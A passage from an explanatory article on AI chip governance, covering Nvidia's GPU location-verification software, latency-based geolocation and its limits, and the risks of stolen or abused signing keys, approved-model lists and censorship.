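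The announcement gave no starting date, list of chips or penalty for refusing, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out. Nvidia can still pressure buyers because it decides who gets its chips. A sales executive at a reseller with a base in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval.

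Software can estimate a chip's location from the time a signal takes to reach it and return. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. At the speed of light in optical fibre, a reply that arrives after 5 milliseconds can have come from at most 500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem further away. A chip in Shanghai would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away. A device in Singapore could answer sooner if someone had copied the chip's secret key to it.

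Checking a chip's location is much cheaper than recognising AI workloads. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Voltgrid News reports an estimate by Georgetown University researchers that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too imprecise to distinguish neighbouring data centres reliably, and the method also can't show who is renting the chip.

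A chip's location doesn't reveal whether it is running a chatbot or a weather model. According to Nvidia's December 2025 description, its Fleet Intelligence software also collects how busy each GPU is and how much of its memory bandwidth it uses, so that operators can find faults and bottlenecks. Researchers have used similar readings to classify jobs. A later rule could require these readings for that purpose, but neither the Chip Security Act nor Nvidia's requirement does.

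### What a key-holder could do

The damage a thief could do with a stolen key depends on the design. If chips need regular licences, the thief can keep forbidden chips running but can't switch off anyone else's. If chips wait for a kill signal, as in Forzani's design, a thief who could send valid signals could disable other people's GPUs. A key that signs new rules is more dangerous than either, because its holder could change what every GPU accepts. A government might not need to steal a key, because it could order a company on its territory to use one, or send soldiers to the building where the company keeps its keys.

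Key-holders could also use their power against competitors. Nvidia is an obvious candidate to run an approved list, but it also develops AI models and invests in AI companies. It could approve a rival's model a month late and cite the safety review as the reason. A key-holder could also delay a rival's licence. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, keeping a developer's 60,000 chips idle for a week would waste about $20 million. Ansari warns that established AI companies could gain influence over the regulator, and that centralised control could suppress academic and open-source research.

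Ank's comparison of an approved list to Apple's App Store also shows how a government could use such a list for censorship. In 2017 Apple's Chinese store dropped apps that helped people get round internet censorship, because Chinese law required it. China's rules for public AI services require their output to reflect "core socialist values", so a Chinese list could leave out a model because of its political answers. Democracies might also be tempted to block models. Several US states banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, and an approved list would let a government extend such a ban to every home.

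A list-keeper could publish every change some weeks before it took effect, in a record that nobody could secretly edit. Owners and journalists could then object in time, and courts could hear appeals. Countries with few chips and data centres would still have little influence over what went on the list.

How the rules can be changed also matters. If three of five key-holders could change the group's membership, they could remove the other two and control every GPU themselves. Designers could require all five signatures for such a change, but then one key-holder could block the replacement of a member whose key had been stolen.
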